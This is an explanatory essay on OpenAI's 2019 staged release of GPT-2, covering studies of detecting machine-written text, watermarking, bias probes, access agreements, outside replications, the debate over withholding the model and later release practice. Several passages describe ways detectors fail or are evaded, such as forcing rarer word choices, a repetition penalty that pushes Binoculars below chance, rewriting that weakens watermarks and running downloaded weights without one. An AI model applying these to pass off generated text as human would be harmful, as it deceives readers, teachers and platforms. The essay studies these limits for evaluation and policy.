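Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, presented a tool that shows the statistical evidence to human readers. The Giant Language model Test Room uses a language model to rank every word in a passage by how likely it was to come next. It colours a word green if it was among the top 10 guesses, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. In the GPT-2 story about unicorns, no generated word was purple and very few were red, while a *New York Times* article had many more of both.

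They tested the tool on 35 students in a university class on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, had a brief tutorial, and then judged five more with them. Students had 90 seconds to decide. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so calling every text fake would have scored 60%, which is higher than the students' accuracy without the colours.

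The improvement is large, but the study had no group that did both rounds without the colours, so some of the gain may have come from practice or the tutorial. The GPT-2 samples also came from a setting that favours likely words, the pattern GLTR reveals. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged that someone could fool the tool by forcing the model to choose rarer words, but they expected this to make the text less coherent and so easier for a reader to doubt.

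There is a more general conflict between fooling people and fooling software. Ippolito and Callison-Burch (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, found that top-k and similar methods had mainly improved text for human readers, while introducing oddities that software could easily find. Plainly sampled text contains strange word choices that alert readers but look statistically natural. Even expert raters misjudged passages of several sentences more than 30% of the time. Solaiman and colleagues describe an earlier version of the work, in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers performed at about chance and students who had first gone through examples as a group did much better. The Cornell surveys also used Mechanical Turk, so their respondents may have been worse than briefed readers at spotting GPT-2 text.

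Solaiman and colleagues expected any detection method based on the text alone to fail eventually, because a perfect language model would produce writing with the same statistics as a person's. They therefore argued for more use of metadata, information about a message other than its words. A platform can see how quickly an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and which accounts are connected. Large platforms already used these signals against spam, and the signals work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

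Metadata can also point to deception, which better text detectors can't establish because people use language models for honest purposes too. Hundreds of accounts posting from one address, for example, are suspicious whatever they post. But usually only the platform has this information, while a teacher with an essay or a reader with a news story has only the text. Solaiman and colleagues thought more organisations, including those in education, might need to track how people produce text, which would mean collecting more data about everyone who writes.

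### Detection and watermarking today

Detectors still do worse on text from sampling methods they weren't trained on. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida generated text with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, under 37 sampling settings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on text from one setting at a time and tested it on text from the others, much as OpenAI did. Detectors trained on nucleus text averaged 93% on other nucleus text, 77% on plainly sampled text and 61% on text from temperatures above 1, which make unlikely words more common. OpenAI's nucleus detector had transferred better, perhaps because its training data mixed many cutoffs, while each of these detectors was trained on only one.

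Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on each. When Dubois and colleagues then replaced the human-written BBC articles in the test with articles from other outlets, accuracy fell to 72% on average. The detector had apparently learned features specific to its human training examples. OpenAI's 95% accuracy figure may have the same weakness, since the human texts in its training and test data came from the same collection.

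Newer zero-shot detectors can fail more dramatically. One, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is under two related language models. Dubois and colleagues measured how often it ranked a synthetic text as more machine-like than a human one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.97 on text generated by nucleus sampling with a 90% cutoff. With a mild penalty on repeated words, the score fell to 0.07 because Binoculars now rated the synthetic texts as more human than the human ones. A second cutoff on the detector's score could correct that error, but the same penalty left another leading detector close to chance. Many of the more extreme settings produce nonsense that a reader would notice. Dubois and colleagues warned against punishing students or anyone else based only on a detector's result.

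With watermarking, the developer adds a hidden signal to the text as the model writes. The program slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and software with the key can later check whether those words appear unusually often. Google DeepMind published one such system, SynthID-Text, in 2024 and uses it in its Gemini chatbot. A watermark can give much clearer evidence than the accidental traces that other detectors rely on, but heavy rewriting weakens it, and it identifies text only from models whose operators add it. Someone running a model from downloaded weights, as anyone could with GPT-2, can leave it out.

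### What the bias probes found

For their own bias probes, OpenAI's staff collected at least 100 outputs for each prompt from both the 774M and the 1.5B model, then read them and sorted them by hand, for example into male, female and genderless. Solaiman and colleagues reported the following patterns:

- GPT-2 usually made a "criminal" male, for crimes ranging from shootings to hacking.
- It made a "victim" male slightly more often than female. Male victims more often suffered shootings, beatings or stabbings, and female victims more often suffered sexual misconduct or domestic abuse.
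- When police described a suspect, it most often called the person white or black.
- It strongly associated "God" with Christianity. Other continuations mentioned philosophers such as Nietzsche or video games such as World of Warcraft.
- Given text in a non-Latin script, it mostly answered in English or a mixture of languages. After a Bangla sentence about eating two bananas a day, one answer was in English and concerned gender and political office.

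Only the language preference changed noticeably with model size. The 1.5B model answered more often in Bangla or related languages, but many of these answers were strings of characters that didn't form words. OpenAI had removed documents that were less than half English from the training data, so this weakness isn't surprising.

For the other probes, Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 774M and 1.5B models. This rules out a large change, but with 100 outputs from each model, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily go unnoticed when the answers are fairly evenly split.

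They compared several of the patterns with American statistics. Men made up 73% of arrests in 2017, for instance, and black people accounted for 27% of arrests but 13% of the population. These figures suggest where an association might come from, but they don't show whether GPT-2 merely repeated a pattern in the web pages it was trained on or exaggerated it. To find out, OpenAI would have had to count the same associations in those pages. It published a list of the 1,000 most common sources, but outside researchers couldn't search the full collection.

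Solaiman and colleagues wrote that no standard method for measuring bias existed and that there were "no unbiased researchers". They warned that replacing "suspect" with a word like "lawbreaker" might change the result, and that their four subjects (gender, race, religion and language) were far from a complete list. The probes covered only what GPT-2 wrote from a short opening, so they can't show how it would behave in a product that screens job applications or answers patients' questions.

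OpenAI summarised its findings in a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses and known limitations. Hugging Face quotes it on its page for GPT-2. OpenAI said it didn't support uses that require generated text to be true, because the model doesn't distinguish fact from fiction. It also advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the biases relevant to that use. The advice was sensible because the important biases depend on the application, but it left most of the work of studying biases to users whom OpenAI couldn't supervise.

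Researchers now commonly test for bias with large, fixed sets of questions, which make it easier to compare models. Questions in BBQ, a widely used set, describe two people from different social groups and ask, for example, which of them committed a crime. In some versions the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names either person is relying on something else, often a stereotype. Other versions include the answer, to test whether a model will ignore the facts in favour of the stereotype. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published BBQ results for their models.

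## How should powerful models be published, and did staged release work?

OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 or supervise its users once the weights were public, so it needed to learn about the model's risks before releasing the largest version. Solaiman and colleagues argued that releasing the four sizes one at a time made this possible. The plan also depended on no one else publishing an equivalent model, because that would end the delay.

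### The argument for releasing in stages

Larger versions of GPT-2 were more useful to everyone, including people with bad intentions. The smaller versions worked the same way but less well. OpenAI could therefore release a small one, watch what people did with it, run its own tests, and use the results to decide whether to release the next size. Meanwhile, researchers could work on defences, and the public could get used to being more suspicious of written text.

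Shevlane reads staged release as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time people know what a technology does to society, it has usually spread too far to be withdrawn. OpenAI hoped to learn about GPT-2's effects faster while slowing its spread.

The early stages also produced evidence of benefits. Developers used the smaller models to correct grammar, write poetry and run text games, and one company built a code-completion tool. Because the uses were so varied, Solaiman and colleagues expected similar benefits from the larger models.

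Staged release relies on a small model being a good guide to a larger one, and for GPT-2 it was only a partial guide. Detectors trained on the smallest model's text did much worse on the largest model's. A larger model may also have an ability that the smaller ones barely show. GPT-3's developers emphasised that it could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which nobody could have studied properly by watching people use the 124M version of GPT-2.

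OpenAI also didn't say in advance how much misuse would stop the next release, so it is hard to know what evidence would have kept the 1.5B model private.

### Recommendations and the sharing agreement

Solaiman and colleagues made three recommendations to AI developers:

- Build frameworks for weighing the benefits of publishing against the risks. OpenAI had found this difficult, and wanted people from other disciplines to help analyse any system that could affect the world outside AI research.
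- Build the legal and technical infrastructure for outside groups to study a model's risks before its release.
- Build channels through which labs can discuss unpublished work. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in replicating GPT-2.

OpenAI made the most progress on the second recommendation, by publishing a summary of the agreement it used with its partners. Partners received a free licence to use the model for approved research. They could not pass the model to anyone else, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end.

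The partner also had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds, which gave researchers some protection if their results only embarrassed the company. But OpenAI would judge what counted as a safety problem, and the summary mentions no outside arbiter. The agreement also significantly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited, which a small research group might reasonably have found hard to accept.

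Each agreement took detailed negotiation, so OpenAI could not easily extend the scheme to hundreds of groups. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genomics projects do with their data. They acknowledged that each additional partner would make a leak more likely. They also worried about researchers who couldn't afford to train large models, and about conflicts of interest when a company decides who may study its product.

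### Who held back in 2019

In July 2019, Askell, Brundage and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, even if all of them would prefer that everyone took care. GPT-2 presented a small version of this problem, because a group that delayed publication gave up some credit for its work, and the delay achieved little if another group published anyway.

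The AI field was badly organised for this kind of cooperation. Shevlane notes that the papers accepted at one large conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations. More than half of the papers had only academic authors, and universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Most of the methods behind GPT-2 were also already public.

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible". More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had released a model equivalent to the 1.5B version. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released one.

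| 2019 | Group | Model | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GROVER team | Up to 1.5B | Smaller generators, training code, all detectors |
| June | Connor Leahy | 1.5B | Code and smaller models |
| June | Facebook and Harvard researchers | 1.4B | Paper, but no weights |
| August | NVIDIA | 8.3B | Training code, but no weights |
| August | Gokaslan and Cohen | 1.5B | Weights and a training dataset |
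| September | Salesforce | 1.6B | Weights |
| September | GROVER team | 1.5B | Weights of its largest generator |

In June, Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he would release his model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project, and Google had given him free computing that he later valued at around $43,000.

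Jack Clark and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 spoke to Leahy the next day. According to Shevlane, Clark described how people might use the model for disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it. Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher thought this model would do little harm, but that AI developers should get used to giving each other time when one of them is worried, because future systems might be far more dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and kept the model private.

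Leahy's model turned out to be poor. In a follow-up post, *Addendum*, he gave its perplexity on LAMBADA as 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2 (lower is better). He doubted that it was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest model, though he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one. His decision not to release it withheld little from the public. It does show that a private conversation could change a stranger's mind, but OpenAI could not talk privately with every capable student.

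OpenAI had no such conversation with Gokaslan and Cohen. They had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access to it, and OpenAI did not reply to the technical questions they emailed. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had built the replication, and that many others could therefore do the same. They also argued that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

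The two students started from the GROVER team's training code, which saved them much of the work, although the team had withheld its largest generator. They estimated that a training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. The whole project used around $500,000 worth, which Google supplied for free, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of this was wasted and that a patient person could train the model for under $10,000. Their model's test results were generally a little worse than those of OpenAI's 1.5B model and better than those of the 774M model.

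Google had a commercial reason to be generous, since researchers who wrote code for its chips were likely to keep using them. It also helped the GROVER and Salesforce teams with computing. NVIDIA, which sells competing chips, had a similar reason to publish its training code. Both companies were making replication cheaper, though neither had any particular wish to undermine OpenAI's plan.

GROVER's lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought that the greatest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers could not then prepare defences. But he knew that some colleagues disagreed, so the team kept the largest generator off the internet and gave it to researchers who asked by email. He vetted them largely by searching for their names on Google. When the team released the model publicly in September, it pointed out that other large models were already available.

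Matching releases by size was also a crude way to match risks. GROVER wrote news stories more reliably than GPT-2, so a GROVER model could be more useful to a propagandist than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how to compare the misuse potential of models with different strengths.

Salesforce's model, CTRL, let users choose a style for its text, such as that of posts on Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Before releasing it, the company consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and other non-profits. The Partnership's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions, including why its researchers might regret publication a year later. In their paper, the Salesforce researchers presented the consultation as a way to bring in values from across society. Shevlane found that only the Partnership's staff had taken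 part and that they had not recommended release. Salesforce told him that its answers to the questions were confidential.

Other companies did hold back models. Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought people were overestimating the risk of fake news. Companies can review their employees' papers before publication, and they have lawyers and public relations staff who worry about bad press. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA had withheld its weights for that reason.

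### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the 1.5B version. Gokaslan and Cohen released their weights just over six months after OpenAI's announcement and about eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own, so during those eleven weeks OpenAI was no longer keeping the capability from anyone.

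The earlier months gave OpenAI and its partners the time they needed to run their studies. In April 2019 a colleague on OpenAI's policy team warned that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" in the research required for good decisions. It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found little evidence of misuse, but nobody can observe what would have happened if it had released all four models in February.

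### The objections of 2019

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic researchers in the field had reacted mostly negatively. Many said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get media attention.

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, disputed the first complaint in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He pointed out that GPT-2 had cut the best perplexity on LAMBADA from 99 to 8.6. He accepted that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power rather than a new algorithm. The lack of a new algorithm affects how much scientific credit OpenAI deserved, but people can misuse a new ability whether or not the method is original. However, the familiar method made GPT-2 easier to copy,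 which strengthened the case that the delay would be short.

The charge of publicity-seeking is harder to settle. OpenAI was raising money in 2019 and had briefed journalists before most researchers could use the model. Its policy staff wanted to reach the public and governments because AI researchers could not deal with misuse alone. As Shevlane observes, a lab that warns about a powerful new ability also draws attention to its own achievement, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it means to warn people or promote itself. The publicity also had a practical drawback because, according to Leahy, the mystery around GPT-2 made replicating it more attractive.

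Other critics said that replication would make withholding the model pointless. One assistant professor at New York University was confident that a single person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Zelikman also expected a public copy within a few months, but he still supported withholding the model. He thought the delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond, and that researchers should work out their rules on an example with fairly low stakes. Even a temporary delay is enough for his argument, provided someone uses the time.

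Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, thought that openness was the better defence. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know about Photoshop are less likely to believe a fake photograph. He suggested that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date in the near future. A fixed date would have reassured researchers but made it harder for OpenAI to act on what it learned at each stage.

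Zelikman replied that the Photoshop comparison fails because people communicate almost entirely through written and spoken language. If they become suspicious of all anonymous text, ordinary online discussion suffers too. The Cornell surveys give some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since many readers noticed errors in GPT-2's stories but still believed the stories. But the surveys didn't test readers who had learned about language models beforehand, so they don't refute Zhang's argument.

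Researchers' strongest complaint was that OpenAI had excluded them. OpenAI named only four partner groups, and everyone else had to wait for the public releases. Zellers told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his team only a demo of a smaller model, with no way to change the sampling method. The team built GROVER partly because it couldn't do its research on those terms. OpenAI's attempt to prevent the spread of GPT-2 therefore gave at least two groups a reason to build their own versions.

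OpenAI staff replied that AI researchers could study detection but had little idea how someone might use GPT-2 to destabilise a government in East Africa, for example. That is a good reason to include experts on disinformation, but it doesn't justify excluding people who study language models.

Giving researchers access is also very different from giving everyone access. Shevlane asked Zellers whether releasing 1,000 machine guns together with 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers agreed that not everyone should have a machine gun, but said researchers would need to examine them to design better protection. His argument about defence supports much wider research access than OpenAI allowed, but it doesn't require public weights, especially since a detector is useful only if websites adopt it.

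### How OpenAI's staff later saw it

Clark looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay, which Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark drew a comparison with financial traders, who can predict events correctly and still lose their money because they get the timing wrong. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20.

Clark concluded from this that people who predict a risk seldom know when it will arrive or how severe it will be, so they should be careful about using the prediction to justify policies now. He warned that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. According to Willison, Clark still supported OpenAI's original call for governments to monitor AI's effects more systematically, which is worth doing when the timing of a risk is uncertain.

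OpenAI gave a different account in a March 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive suddenly, which made it sensible to practise by treating weak systems with excessive caution, as it did when it withheld GPT-2. OpenAI now expected more continuous progress and planned to learn by deploying each system and improving the next, which it calls iterative deployment.

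Brundage, who had left the company, publicly objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which foreshadowed iterative deployment. The record from May 2019 onwards supports him. OpenAI's case is stronger for February, when it had published no plan for the larger models and some staff did regard the decision as practice. But practising makes sense as long as later models will be more dangerous, even if the danger increases gradually.

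### Release practice since GPT-2

A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that offering GPT-3 through an API was a way to follow up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". Unlike staged release, the API let outside researchers study the model without receiving a copy. OpenAI could also vet developers and block particular uses instead of withholding the model from everyone.

The API worked as a control partly because GPT-3 was expensive to copy. Training it took more than 100 times as much computing as training GPT-2. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Shevlane knew of no equivalent model with public weights.

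OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The same policy employee said the reasons were basically the same as for GPT-2. Staff had worried about surveillance, but users found they could combine CLIP with other software to generate pictures from descriptions. OpenAI learned from the early release about this use, which it hadn't given much thought to.

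The Partnership on AI put its questions for researchers on its website. It had held a dinner with OpenAI in March 2019, where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. They didn't agree, but one manager from a major lab left keen to consider such a check.

*Open for Business* (2023), a critique of how companies use the word "open", draws on Solaiman's idea of a gradient to show that the label covers very different things, and that some developers apply it to systems outsiders can barely examine or reuse. GPT-2 is a good example, since OpenAI eventually published all the weights but never the full training dataset. Gokaslan and Cohen's substitute for that dataset was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*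 (2023).

Commercial strategy also began to shape OpenAI's thinking about open models. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted by Willison (2026), Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before a competitor did. He thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models, which OpenAI had hoped to do through caution in 2019, and would make it harder for new projects to get funding.

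OpenAI next released the weights of language models in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b together. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the larger model for biology and cybersecurity to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. The Middlebury group had similarly fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts, but OpenAI was now testing for much graver harms. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had advised OpenAI in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* to choose a good licence, because people have little time to adopt a model before a better one replaces it. A nine-month staged release would use up much of that time.

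In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was very good at hacking. Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic was trying to give others time to prepare. OpenAI had mostly asked its partners to study GPT-2, whereas the organisations with access to Mythos Preview could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.
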